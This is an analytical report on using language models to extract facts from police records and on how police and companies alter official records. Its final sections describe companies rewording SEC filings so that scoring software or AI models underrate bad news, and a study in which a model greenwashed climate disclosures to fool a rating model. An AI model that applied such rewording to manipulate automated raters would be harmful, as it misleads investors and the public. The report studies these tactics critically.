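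In the British logs, the model nearly always gave the same answer on every run when it found nothing. When its most frequent answer was "strong", only half to two-thirds of the texts got that answer all five times, and some got "none" on one run and "strong" on another. The Boston results are similar. When GPT-4o answered "negative" all ten times, the human label matched in 99 to 100% of cases. When it answered "positive" all ten times, the label matched in about 90% of cases for homelessness and substance misuse. "Inconclusive" answers rarely matched the human label in more than 70 to 80% of cases, however often the model repeated them.

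Relins and Birks conclude that screening is reliable only when runs are combined, which seems too strong. Most of the negatives were unanimous across runs, so a single run would have produced nearly all of them, but it would not have shown which were doubtful.

Running the model several times also can't remove an error it makes every time. If it always mistakes a hotel stay for homelessness, five runs will give the same wrong label. The percentages of flagged logs in the table above were each based on five runs and were still far too high.

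### Why models are better at finding nothing

A log about a stolen bicycle usually contains no words related to mental illness, and reporting their absence takes little judgment. Confirming a positive is harder, because "confused" can mean illness, drink or a blow to the head. The prompt may add to the difficulty by asking for passages that might be evidence, since a model can then cite a hospital visit when the log contains nothing stronger.

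The other reason is the low base rate. The model flagged 290 logs for homelessness, and the corrected estimate is 87, so at best three flags in ten were right. A model that always answered "no evidence" would be right for 97% of the logs, so the important figure is the number of real cases among the logs the model discards.

The reviewer found at most one such miss for three of the indicators, but 5 in 131 for mental ill health. At that rate, the model would have missed signs of mental ill health in about 80 of the 2,101 discarded logs, or more than a tenth of all the logs with such signs. The true number may be lower, because the reviewer's sample deliberately included many difficult texts.

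This trade-off suits research. Someone studying mental ill health could read the 876 flagged logs and a random sample of the rest, to estimate what the model missed, instead of reading all 2,977. But the labels are a bad basis for decisions about individual people. If a force sent a housing worker to everyone the model flagged as homeless, most of the visits would be to people with homes. Relins and Birks advise against using the labels to flag or prioritise individual cases, even when the model has been run repeatedly.

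### From loose pages to cases in California

California's Police Records Access Project uses models to build a public archive. In 2018 the state passed the Right to Know Act, which lets anyone request certain files on police shootings, serious injuries and misconduct. Journalists from 40 newsrooms, working with universities and civil rights groups, sent requests to nearly 700 agencies. On 4 August 2025 they put about 1.5 million pages online. The archive covers about 12,000 use-of-force cases and more than 2,000 misconduct cases, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry *Police Records Access Project*.

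The Police Records Access Project's files arrived in no usable order, and a single scan might contain reports, interview transcripts and memos. *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that did much of the technical work, describes how models extracted facts such as dates, names and places, whether a date was typed at the top of a page or handwritten at the bottom. The team used these facts to group documents about the same event, since one death can produce a police report, an internal investigation and a coroner's report. People supervised the grouping throughout, according to HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible*.

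Small reading errors can cause larger ones at this stage. Suppose a man dies in hospital three days after his arrest. If the model mistakes the date of death for the date of the incident, the software may treat the coroner's report as a separate case and count the death twice. If the software merges two arrests on the same street, it could put an officer's name in the wrong file. The project's totals therefore depend partly on the models' output, even though every page is an original record.

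Models also improve the site's search. Officers list pepper spray among their equipment in nearly every report, so a search for the term returns many cases in which nobody used it. The site ranks results using model-written summaries, which moves cases where an officer sprayed someone towards the top. The original text of each result must still contain the search term.

To measure accuracy, staff label samples by hand and compare them with the models' output. The samples cover every year and every type of agency, according to *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, an article in Current by editors at the broadcaster KQED. Staff also read every case that the software flags as misconduct. HRDAG put precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) ahead of recall because publishing a false fact does serious harm, and that is the right priority for an archive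 that names people. But only the labelled samples can reveal misconduct cases that a model classified as something else, and HRDAG mentions high thresholds in its accounts without giving the figures.

*Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) reports figures for one narrower task, finding the page on which an agency tells an officer that he is the subject of a complaint. This page shows when the investigation began and what the original allegations were. There were about 2.8 million pages to search by then, and running a large model on each one would have cost too much.

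Andrews had GPT-4o-mini label a sample of pages, and human reviewers found that about 88% of the labels they checked were correct. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the labels using an image of each page. It agreed with people 91.5% of the time and tended to choose "notice" on doubtful pages. Andrews used its labels to train a very small classifier that works mainly from word counts. At first the classifier confused these notices with letters to witnesses, which use almost the same words, so Andrews added features that record whether "you" appears near "subject" or near "witness". On 462 pages that people had checked, the final version found 92.7% of the notices, and 72.7% of the pages it flagged were notices.

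The classifier gives 91.4% of the collection a score below 0.1, so those 2.6 million pages can go unread. No test page scoring below 0.1 was a notice, but the test was tiny compared with the collection. If one in a thousand low-scoring pages were a notice, the test would probably not have included any of them, and about 2,600 notices would go unread.

### Officers' names in New Orleans

In early work with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Ibrahim and Shah's *Using large language models for structured information extraction* compared a language model with an older technique on the same kind of material. The Innocence Project New Orleans wanted the name and role of every officer in its wrongful conviction files so that it could look for other people the same officers had helped convict.

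The older technique, pattern matching, searches for a rank such as "detective" or "sgt." followed by a name. It finds "Detective Martin Venezia" but misses him wherever a witness just says "Venezia".

| Documents | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Pattern matching | 0.845 | 0.518 |
| Police reports | GPT-4, best setting | 0.981 | 0.840 |
| Court transcripts | Pattern matching | 0.866 | 0.428 |
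| Court transcripts | GPT-4, best setting | 0.557 | 0.919 |

GPT-4 found far more of the officers in both kinds of document, but nearly half of the names it listed from the transcripts were wrong. Ibrahim and Shah accepted these errors and put recall ahead of precision, the reverse of the choice in California. They planned to check the names against a state database of officers, which would remove many of the false ones, but no later step could recover a name that the model had missed.

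The exact figures deserve little weight, because GPT-4's best results come from only five police reports and four transcripts and are the best of several settings. At a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, precision on police reports was 0.517 instead of 0.981. This comparison is only rough, since the two tests apparently used different reports: one set of five contained 125 officers' names and the other contained 66.

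Some of the omissions may have happened before the models read anything. The files ran to hundreds of pages, more than the models could take at once, so software split them into overlapping pieces and passed on the 20 it ranked most relevant. The models could not find an officer's name that appeared only in the other pieces.

Ibrahim and Shah also ran the model repeatedly, but they pooled the names from all the runs instead of taking a vote. Pooling catches names that a single run misses, but keeps every false one. The gains became small after about four runs.

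According to Ibrahim and Shah, 78% of wrongful convictions in Orleans Parish have been linked to a failure by law enforcement to share evidence that favoured the defence. In such a case, the most important page may be one that the defence never received, and even perfect extraction from the files it did receive would miss it.

### What the agencies hold back

California's law makes public only the files on shootings, force that seriously injured or killed someone, and certain kinds of misconduct that the agency itself has confirmed. If an agency investigates an officer for lying and clears him, it has no misconduct finding to disclose. An agency that investigates its officers honestly can therefore look worse in the database than one that never upholds a complaint.

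Agencies also control when they release files. They may withhold them while an investigation is active, and many answered the coalition late or sent only part of what it had asked for. The database therefore likely undercounts incidents from recent years.

The law requires agencies to release records of force that caused "great bodily injury", but some interpreted the phrase so narrowly that they withheld important files. HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database* gives the example of Richmond, where journalists had to sue for a large set of records. The records showed that the city's police had caused significant injuries 122 times in six years, and that more than half of the incidents involved police dogs. Before the lawsuit, a researcher using Richmond's released files would have badly underestimated the number of injuries, even if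 a model had extracted every date and name correctly.

Police in Vallejo, another Californian city, had reported six incidents of great bodily injury, according to the Vallejo Sun's *As Vallejo police use of force escalates, liability claims pile up*. When the paper asked for the videos, the city said that two of the incidents belonged in a lower category, for which it didn't have to release any video. This may have been an honest correction, but the timing was convenient for the city. The department's statistics had also shown no use of dogs in 2022, until the paper asked about a bite from that year that cost the city $40,000 to settle.

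Some records no longer exist. Open Vallejo's *Court rules Vallejo illegally destroyed evidence in police killings* (2023) reports that the newsroom's lawsuit brought out about 14,700 pages of records and photographs on 66 incidents. The city kept withholding other records even after Open Vallejo had identified specific documents.

Redaction removes more information, and the archive itself withholds some files. Agencies are supposed to black out victims' personal details before releasing a file, but they often failed to. HRDAG found the names of sexual assault survivors, home addresses and Social Security numbers. The project uses models to detect such details and keeps the affected files off the public site. It also hasn't processed images, audio or video for search yet. As a result, some case pages show no documents. Protecting a survivor's name justifies withholding files, but someone who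 searches for an officer and finds nothing can't conclude that the officer has a clean record.

The project looks for missing files by comparing its cases with three state databases on force, deaths in custody and complaints, then asking agencies about any incident that appears only in the databases. It has found thousands of cases this way that agencies might never have released. But the agencies also supply the state's data. The comparison works well when an agency reported an incident to the state but didn't send the project the file. If the agency never reported the incident, or put it in a lower category from the start, both sources may lack it.

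Better extraction can't make up for this. Imagine two police departments that each seriously injure 100 people, 60 of them with dogs. One releases every file. The other decides that most bites aren't "great bodily injury" and releases 45 files, five of them involving dogs. A perfect model would find that dogs caused 60% of the injuries in the first city and 11% in the second. A worse model might get 9% or 14% for the second city, and improving it would only bring the answer closer to 11%, rather than the true 60%. Labelling a sample of the 45 files by hand wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the labels would match the model's output.

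Even a complete file can give a misleading account of a death. Tarak Shah, the HRDAG data scientist who helped run the project, noticed many cases in which someone died after officers used force, such as a choke hold on a person lying face down, and the medical examiner's report gave a cause like "acute drug toxicity". In California, the medical examiner can be part of the sheriff's department. Whether drugs were the cause is a medical question, and the answer varies from case to case. A model that extracts "acute drug toxicity" has recorded the stated cause correctly, but anyone who uses that field to count deaths caused by police will leave these people out.

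## Police data altered when it was used to judge the police

The officers whose stops Abrams and Choi analysed had little reason to lie, because unlawful stops rarely had consequences for them. Police in Connecticut and Washington, DC had more at stake in their data, and investigators later looked for signs that they had falsified it. Neither case involved a language model, but both show what can happen to official records when people use them to judge the officers who wrote them.

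Police can alter their data in four ways. They can invent a record of something that never happened, omit a record of something that did, put a real event in the wrong category, or describe it in misleadingly favourable words.

### Traffic tickets in Connecticut

A 1999 Connecticut law requires the state to collect data on racial profiling by police. Troopers report their own traffic stops, including the driver's race. In 2023 auditors from the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project compared these reports with the court system's records of tickets.

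Each ticket should appear in two databases. The trooper reports the stop to the profiling database, and the ticket goes to the Centralized Infraction Bureau, which keeps the court system's data. Comparing the two is a cross-check, which tests a record against evidence its author doesn't control. The matching has to rely on details both systems hold, such as the officer, the date and the time, so a mistyped badge number can make one real ticket look like an invented record in one system and an omitted record in the other.

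According to *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2023), the auditors found at least 26,000 overreported records (3.2%) from 2014 to 2021, meaning tickets in the profiling database with no match in the court data. They also found at least 16,000 underreported records (2.4%) from 2015 to 2021, meaning tickets in the court data with no matching stop in the profiling database. The number of errors fell each year.

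The mismatches overstated the number of white drivers, according to FOX61's *'Significant failures'*. The auditors didn't try to determine whether officers had lied or been careless.

Even a few per cent of bad records can matter in a study of racial profiling. In an invented, extreme case, troopers write 1,000 tickets, 300 of them to drivers who aren't white. If they leave 24 of those 300 out of the database and add 32 tickets for nonexistent white drivers, it will show 276 tickets to drivers who aren't white out of a total of 1,008. Their share falls from 30% to 27.4%, and studies of police bias often depend on smaller differences.

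The governor asked Deirdre Daly, a former US attorney, to find out whether the officers had done this on purpose. Her team at the law firm Finn Dixon & Herling (2024) interviewed 89 people and reviewed internal emails. The team agreed that the inaccuracies were significant, but concluded that far fewer officers had falsified records than the audit suggested. CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) quotes its conclusion that 74 of the 81 active officers flagged were "not likely to have engaged in intentional misconduct". The team also found no evidence that anyone had meant to skew the racial data.

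News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets* lists several innocent explanations: officers were badly trained and entered data sloppily, the software had faults, and dispatchers and troopers misunderstood each other. Some stops had also ended in "town tickets", which don't appear in the court's infractions database.

The town-ticket explanation is strong because anyone can check it. The tickets exist, but the auditors searched a database that would never contain them. Sloppiness is harder to test, because an officer who had invented tickets would also have good reason to blame bad typing and would be unlikely to have described his plan in an email. For some of the 74, the finding probably means only that investigators lacked evidence of a lie.

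The other seven, six troopers and a constable, may have falsified data. One trooper apparently entered verbal warnings as infractions to look more productive to his supervisors. His motive had nothing to do with race, but false records like his still distort the racial data. If a trooper invents a whole stop, he also has to choose a race for the driver, and "white" may seem the least likely to attract attention.

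The verdict covers only officers who were still serving. The audit had identified 130 troopers with unusually many discrepancies. Ken Barone, whose group carried it out, told Connecticut Public (2024) that a number of officers with discrepancies had already retired. The ACLU of Connecticut (2024) criticised the investigation as too narrow. The state police also ran an internal investigation of 13 troopers and three constables. It was complete and under administrative review in June 2024, according to *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*, a statement from the state's public safety department (DESPP).

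### Crime categories in Washington

In Washington the dispute was about how police classified crimes. The Metropolitan Police Department publishes a daily crime report that covers only nine categories of felony. If police put a shooting in any other category, it does not appear in the published figures, although the department still has a record of it.

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee began an investigation in August 2025, soon after President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., and took control of its police. Its staff interviewed eight current and former district commanders. The committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) alleges that the police chief, Pamela Smith, pressured commanders to classify crimes as less serious offences, humiliated those who reported rising crime and removed some from their posts.

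One commander described a shooting in which nobody was hit. He reported it to his superior as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which counts in the daily report. After a call to an executive assistant chief, the superior told him that it sounded like endangerment with a firearm, which doesn't count. The commander asked, "are you asking me or telling me", was told again that it was endangerment, and accepted the classification.

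The eight interviews are good evidence of pressure, especially since several commanders gave similar accounts, but they can't show how many crimes police misclassified. The majority's staff also chose which passages to print. Smith, who had announced her resignation days before the report came out, denied any wrongdoing.

The committee's Democrats drew a different conclusion from the same interviews, arguing in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (House Oversight Democrats, 2025) that the investigation was meant to cover up the administration's lies about crime in the city. Lybrand's *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe* (2026) quotes their statement that the commanders "uniformly testified" to a significant fall in crime since 2023. That doesn't contradict the commanders' testimony about pressure, because crime can fall while a police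 chief makes the fall look larger.

The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, did look at reports in a separate inquiry. Her office found that police had misclassified a significant number of them, which made crime appear lower. Neither her office nor the committee found grounds for criminal charges, according to the Associated Press (2025).

The size of the distortion is unclear. The police union pointed out that federal data showed violent crime rising by nearly 2% in 2024, while the city reported a 28% fall, according to WTOP News' *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* (2026). The federal system defines offences differently, which could explain some of the gap.

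Misclassification alone would have to be enormous to explain the recorded fall in violent crime. If violent crimes had actually risen from 1,000 one year to 1,020 the next, but police recorded only 720 in the second year, they would have had to misclassify 300 crimes, or 29% of the second year's total. Homicides are much harder to reclassify, and Justice Department figures in SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* show that they fell from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025. Violence probably did fall, though we can't tell from homicides how much other violent crime fell.

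In May 2026, after an internal investigation, the department had 13 members on administrative leave and facing possible dismissal. Some of them were already on leave over other matters. The interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, said that nobody had been fired and gave no details of the findings. A lawyer for one of the 13 told the Washington Post that revising reports was common practice and that the investigation had wrongly included some officers. A former district commander whom the department put on leave in 2025 also denies wrongdoing, according to Police1's *Multiple D.C. police leaders face termination amid crime data probe, report says*.

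In July, Washington's inspector general reported on the police department's crime data from 2015 to 2025. Fields (2026) writes in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* that the report described a prolonged breakdown of these controls but didn't indicate fraud or intent. In 2013, the department had dissolved an independent unit that reviewed crime reports. The inspector general found that without this unit, officers misclassified crimes and supervisors approved incomplete explanations. The report recommended a permanent review unit with trained staff who can send reports back for correction.

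The inspector general was examining the department's controls, and a finding that they failed doesn't clear the people who used them. The problems began long before Smith became chief, so her alleged pressure can't explain all of them. But weak controls make pressure more effective, because nobody independent is there to object when a superior changes a category.

A language model could compare each report's narrative with its category, and flag a report that describes someone firing at a person but lists only endangerment. It would have trouble with the narrative "shots fired, no injuries", because that doesn't identify the gunman's target. Such omissions make misclassification harder to spot, whether or not they are deliberate. A model trained on the department's past classifications could do even worse, because it would learn to repeat the misclassifications.

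### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

When police don't record a crime, there is no narrative to check, so auditors have to look for the crime in other records. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, did this for all 43 forces in England and Wales and published the results in *Crime-recording: making the victim count*.

The inspectors sampled incidents that the public had reported to the police. For each one, they decided whether the national rules required the force to record a crime, then checked whether it had done so. The samples were large enough for a national estimate but too small to rank individual forces.

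The inspectors estimated that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The rate was 33% for violence against the person and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also found that about a fifth of the decisions they checked to cancel recorded crimes were wrong, including decisions to cancel more than 200 rapes.

The inspectors attributed much of this to poor knowledge of the rules, weak supervision and heavy workloads. A crime is missing from the figures whether an overworked officer forgot to record it or deliberately left it out. Later inspections found much better recording, so the 19% figure, which describes the period before the report, shouldn't be applied to British police data today.

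The improvement in recording created a problem for anyone who judges police by recorded crime. Suppose the public reports 1,000 violent crimes to a force every year. If the force starts recording 900 of them instead of 670, recorded violent crime will rise by 34% even though the amount of violence hasn't changed. A chief who expects criticism for that rise has a reason not to improve recording.

### Which alterations leave a trace

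None of these checks would catch all four kinds of alteration. Each depends on someone else having a record of the same event, or on the agency keeping an audit trail (a history of who created, changed, read and approved a record).

| Alteration | Example | Possible trace | When the trace is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a record | A ticket for a driver who doesn't exist | The court has no such ticket | The invented stop "ended in a warning" |
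| Omitting a record | A reported assault that police never record | The log of the victim's call | Nobody called |
| Changing the category | An assault entered as endangerment | The audit trail, or a narrative describing an assault | A superior chose the category before anyone entered it |
| Wording it favourably | A bare account of a stop with "pulling on door handles" added | Footage or a witness | Nobody else saw the stop |

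The Connecticut audit could detect invented tickets because the court should have had copies of real ones. Verbal warnings never reach the court, so a trooper could invent any number of them, or leave out real stops that had ended in one, and the two databases would still match.

An audit trail would show if someone changed an assault to endangerment after the report was entered. But commanders in Washington testified that they had to tell their superiors about certain crimes before entering them in the records system. If the superior decides the category over the phone, the first version entered is already the altered one, and the audit trail shows no change. The commander's shooting case came to light because he told congressional staff about the call.

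Favourable wording usually leaves the least evidence of manipulation, because the event is real, the category fits the narrative, and every other database also records the stop. If an officer adds the detail about the door handles before he submits his report, only footage or a witness can expose the addition.

### When altering a record pays

An officer who wants a bad stop to look lawful has to weigh what he could gain against the effort and the risk of getting caught. Altering the record pays if

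r × B > E + p × F

Here r is the chance that someone will judge the record, and B is the officer's benefit from passing that review, so his expected gain is r × B. E is the effort of altering the record, p is the chance that someone detects and can prove the lie, and F is the penalty.

Suppose lawyers review 4% of narratives, as in the city Abrams and Choi studied. The other numbers here are invented. Avoiding a reprimand is worth $200 to an officer, typing a false detail takes effort he values at $2, and losing his career would cost him $50,000. At first, his chance of getting caught is 1 in 1,000.

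| Situation | Expected gain | Effort plus expected penalty | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers read 4% of narratives | $8 | $52 | No |
| A model reads every narrative | $200 | $52 | Yes |
| The department adds cross-checks that catch 1 lie in 200 | $200 | $252 | No |
| Investigators dismiss nine in ten of the lies they catch as mistakes | $200 | $27 | Yes |

The model multiplies the expected gain by 25 because it processes every report, but it doesn't increase the risk because it is given only the narrative. Companies have a similar incentive when they word their filings for the software that investors use.

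Cross-checks make lying riskier. With these numbers, the department has to catch only about one lie in 250 to make lying unprofitable. That rate is so low only because the penalty is severe. If the worst outcome were another reprimand worth $200, the department would have to catch 99% of lies. The size of the sample it must check depends on how common the lies are.

The last row resembles the difficulty in Connecticut, where mismatches were fairly easy to find but many had innocent causes, so an officer who had lied could plausibly claim a typing error. Better training and data entry would prevent mistakes and also help catch liars, because a mismatch would be more suspicious if honest officers rarely produced one.

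The calculation is different when the pressure comes from superiors. If the testimony from Washington is accurate, a commander who refused to lower a category risked public humiliation or losing his job. This gave him more reason to comply, and he could reasonably expect his superiors not to report him. If a department relies on those same superiors to check its records, p, the chance of being caught, will probably stay close to zero.

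### What restrains most officers

The inequality treats officers as if they cared only about their own gains and losses, and most people don't behave that way. Many officers would refuse to write a false report even if they were certain to get away with it. One can add this reluctance to the right-hand side as a cost M:

r × B > E + p × F + M

No row in the table comes close to $10,000, so an officer who would need at least that much to lie in a report would not be tempted. The law also deters him, since knowingly falsifying an official record can be a crime. Defence lawyers can also use a proven lie to attack his testimony in later cases.

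Police who learn of a new automated review probably won't all start lying in their reports. In Connecticut, overreported records made up 3.2% of the total, and the investigators thought that most of the flagged officers had probably made honest mistakes. In Abrams and Choi's city, officers left some inadequate narratives unaltered.

But these restraints are weaker for some alterations than for others. An officer who invents a driver knows that he is lying, and a prosecutor can show that the driver doesn't exist. If he instead records a shooting as endangerment, he can say, perhaps sincerely, that he saw no sign that the gunman was aiming at anyone. Criminal liability does little to deter a judgment that a reasonable person could defend. The commander in Washington seems to have doubted the new classification but accepted it when a superior insisted.

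Changes to a report's wording are even easier to excuse, because an officer may half believe the detail he adds. M may therefore be close to zero for these changes, which are also the hardest to detect.

Even if officers rarely falsify reports overall, they may also falsify a large share of the reports that matter most. Suppose officers alter 10 of 1,000 narratives, and all 10 are among the 50 that led to a complaint. Then 99% of the narratives would be free of deliberate falsehood, but an investigator who used a model to review the complaints would be relying on an altered account in one case out of five.

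## Company filings rewritten for machine readers

The best evidence that institutions reword official records for machine readers comes from companies. Companies with shares on US stock exchanges must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investment funds have long used software to score the text. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) concluded in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* that companies write differently when they expect such software to process their filings. The final version appeared in the Review of Financial Studies in 2023, but the figures below come from the June 2022 draft.

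### Counting machine readers

Until June 2017, the SEC published a log of every download from its website. Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine on any day when it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies, and they also counted requests from web crawlers. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39% of all downloads to 78%. They defined a company's expected machine readership as the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads its filings received over the previous four quarters. They used past downloads because a company can't know who will download a report it is still writing.

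A program that downloads a filing may never analyse it, so the download count is an upper limit on machine reading. Half of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, which trade on statistical models. But the top 20 investors made only about 2.5 million machine downloads between 2004 and 2016, less than 2% of the total for 2016 alone. Data vendors and researchers presumably made many of the others. Trading speed is better evidence that machines act on the text. When expected machine downloads are one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing's release comes 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

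An increase of one standard deviation in this study corresponds to nearly six times as many machine downloads. Much of that spread comes from growth over the years, so two companies filing in the same year will usually differ by less. The study's effects per standard deviation therefore overstate the typical difference between two such companies.

### Two lists of negative words

Cao and colleagues first examine formatting, using a readability score that averages five features, such as how easily software can separate tables from text and whether the filing depends on external exhibits. They contrast a 2005 filing by the restaurant chain Applebee's, in which no tags mark where the first table begins and ends, with a 2012 filing by the Bank of Hawaii that tags every table, row and cell. The two would look much the same in a web browser. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads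 is associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in readability, while other downloads have no clear relationship with it.

Tone is harder to measure. The usual method counts how many of a filing's words appear on a list of negative words. For years researchers used a general-purpose Harvard dictionary that counts "liability" as negative, although in a company's accounts it just means a debt. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents. By their count, almost three quarters of the Harvard dictionary's negative words aren't normally negative in finance. Their list became the leading one for software that scores filings.

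This gave Cao and colleagues a before-and-after comparison. If companies write for the software, those with many machine readers should cut the words on the new list after 2011, but they have no such reason to cut words that only the Harvard dictionary counts. If they were merely having better years, one would expect both counts to fall. The regression is

negative words = β₁ · downloads × after 2011 + β₂ · downloads + controls + company and year levels + error

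where β₂ is the relationship between machine downloads and negative words before 2011, and β₁ is how much it changed afterwards. The study leaves out filings from 2011 itself.

### How much the wording changed

The table converts the study's estimates into words per 10,000. The last column gives the extra change after 2011 for a company with one standard deviation more machine downloads. Some words are on several lists, so adding the rows together would count those words more than once.

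| Type of word | Average per 10,000 words | Extra change after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, finance list | 163 | −9 |
| Negative, Harvard dictionary | 404 | +5 |
| Litigation ("claimant") | 97 | −10 |
| Uncertainty ("approximate") | 143 | −4 |
| Weak commitment ("possibly") | 52 | −6 |
| Strong commitment ("always") | 30 | −1 |

These changes are small. A company with twice as many machine downloads as another would have cut three or four more negative words per 10,000. A person would never notice the difference, but a fund that ranks thousands of companies by their count of negative words might.

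The rise in the Harvard row suggests that some companies replaced words on the finance list with other negative words. (One sentence in the draft describes the opposite swap, but the estimates suggest this one.) An investor who read such a filing would still find the bad news, while software that counted words from the finance list would find less of it.

The effect also varied with what companies stood to gain or lose. It was about a third larger among the quarter of companies that most needed outside financing, and 40% smaller among companies in the industries where lawsuits were most likely. The lawsuit result is statistically stronger (p = 0.027, compared with 0.071 for financing). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which give half the p-value of the more usual two-sided tests.

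Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT considers word order and context, so swapping one word won't necessarily change how it rates a sentence. The download log had ended by then, so the team instead used the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. After 2018, companies with a larger share held by these firms cut negative sentences from the part of their annual reports where managers explain the results. If the paper gives the share of negative sentences in per cent, as it does for its word counts, a ten-percentage-point increase in such ownership meant about four fewer negative sentences per 1,000. A second measure, based on how many people have IT degrees in the states where a company's investors have their headquarters, gave a result in the same direction.

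The BERT result is weaker evidence than the word-list result. It compares filings from 2016 and 2017 with those from 2019, so it has only one year of data after BERT's release. It also relies on sentence scores from a finance version of BERT. The paper describing that version dates from 2020, so companies writing in 2019 probably couldn't have tested their drafts on it.

### Did machine readers cause the change?

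The word-list comparison rules out several other explanations. The regression compares each company with itself, so companies that always write gloomily can't produce the result, and neither can a change that affected all companies equally in a given year. The gap between the two word counts moved in parallel for filings with many and few machine downloads until 2011 and diverged only afterwards, which counts against a long-running trend. Journals take years to publish a paper, and the delay is unpredictable, so the list is unlikely to have appeared just as companies were changing their style for some other reason.

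But large companies have more machine downloads, and their filings may have changed for reasons unrelated to machine readers. The regression adjusts for company size and human downloads, but it assumes that their effects on tone were the same before and after 2011. If, for example, large companies hired more communications staff after the financial crisis and the new staff toned down the filings, the regression would wrongly attribute part of that change to machine readers.

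The crisis could also have affected the two word counts differently. Words like "restructuring" and "restatement" (a correction of earlier accounts) describe trouble that fades in a recovery, whereas "liability" appears in good years and bad. Cao and colleagues added controls for forced departures of chief executives, restatements and restructurings, and the result held. Other bad news, such as falling sales, could still have affected the result.

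The timing also leaves some doubt. Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009, and between 2009 and 2011 the SEC phased in a rule that companies supply their financial statements in a machine-readable format. Other researchers cited the paper only 10 times before 2011 and 243 times by 2013, and this slow spread fits a later reaction. But executives could also learn from the list which words human investors dislike, so some may have dropped those words for human readers.

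There is anecdotal evidence that the change in tone was deliberate. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that trading algorithms might pick up. Machine readers probably caused part of the change, especially since the other count fell and the Harvard count didn't, but the size of their effect is much less certain.

### Formatting, tone and false content

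The study has two main results. Better table tags reduce reading errors without making the filings less useful to human readers, but favourable wording can lead software to score a company too highly even when every sentence is true. The study doesn't compare the text with what happened at the company, so it doesn't test for false content, which is a record error.

Across all companies, "restatement" was among the words whose use fell most after 2011, with drops of 10% to 35%. Fewer companies may have had to correct their accounts, or companies may have described the corrections in other words or left some out. Only the omissions would be errors in the record. The controls for actual restatements help account for a real fall in corrections, but a word count misses both reworded and omitted ones. Telling those apart would require checking each filing against a list of restatements from another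 source.

Tone can also become a less useful signal. Cao and colleagues found that negative words predicted share returns less well after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to avoid them. However, trading on a published signal also tends to weaken it, so the decline doesn't prove that companies changed their wording.

### Filings written for language models

Investors no longer depend on word lists, and many now put a filing into ChatGPT or Claude and ask questions about it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies are drafting their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. DFIN, which sells filing services to companies, has published advice titled *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). Both pages concern visible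 text rather than hidden instructions like those found in court filings.

Measurements of the effect are still weak. Ervine (2025), in *Writing MD&A for Robots*, describes a study by Keren Bar-Hava of 80 management discussions from 20 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. Bar-Hava had ChatGPT and Gemini score each text for signs that it was written for machines and for signs of manipulated tone. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high on both. Companies with weak finances scored higher for manipulation, but this is partly because the index counts upbeat language "despite poor financials" as a warning sign. The two models gave nearly the same scores, so the scoring is consistent, but it could still be wrong. A structured, impersonal style could also come from companies using ChatGPT to write, whoever they expect to read it.

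More companies seem to be using AI to write their filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than five million sentences from the sections where US companies disclose their risks. The number of sentences flagged as AI-generated rose by 38% after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors seemed to learn less from sections with more of them. A 38% rise means that the detection method was already flagging sentences before ChatGPT existed. Many of those were probably false alarms, so the true growth may have been much steeper. If investors did learn less, the likely problem is vague wording, which can hide a risk even when nobody is trying to fool a machine.

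Companies also have reasons to improve their tone for human readers. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* summarises a study of small investors' Google searches and Reddit posts, which found that tone had the strongest effect on their attention and readability had none. But tone can be a poor guide to substance. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) used language models to analyse the climate disclosures of 828 US-listed companies and found that tone had little connection with numerical targets such as net-zero pledges.

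### Rewording that keeps the facts

Studies of real filings can't easily separate the effect of wording from the effect of events, because both change from year to year. An experiment can hold the events fixed and change only the wording.

*Judging It, Washing It* (2025) used one model to rewrite companies' climate disclosures and test another model that rates them. Without constraints, the rewriting model was very good at greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is. It helped poorly rated answers most. This shows that a model's rating can depend heavily on how an answer is written, although some of the improvement could come from false claims that the rewriting model added or changed.

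To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to decide what counts as a fact. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses a model to rewrite executives' presentations in different tones while preserving the financial figures. Preserving the figures is a loose standard, since "Sales fell 5% because we lost our largest customer" could become "sales settled 5% lower in a year of transition", which omits the reason for the fall.

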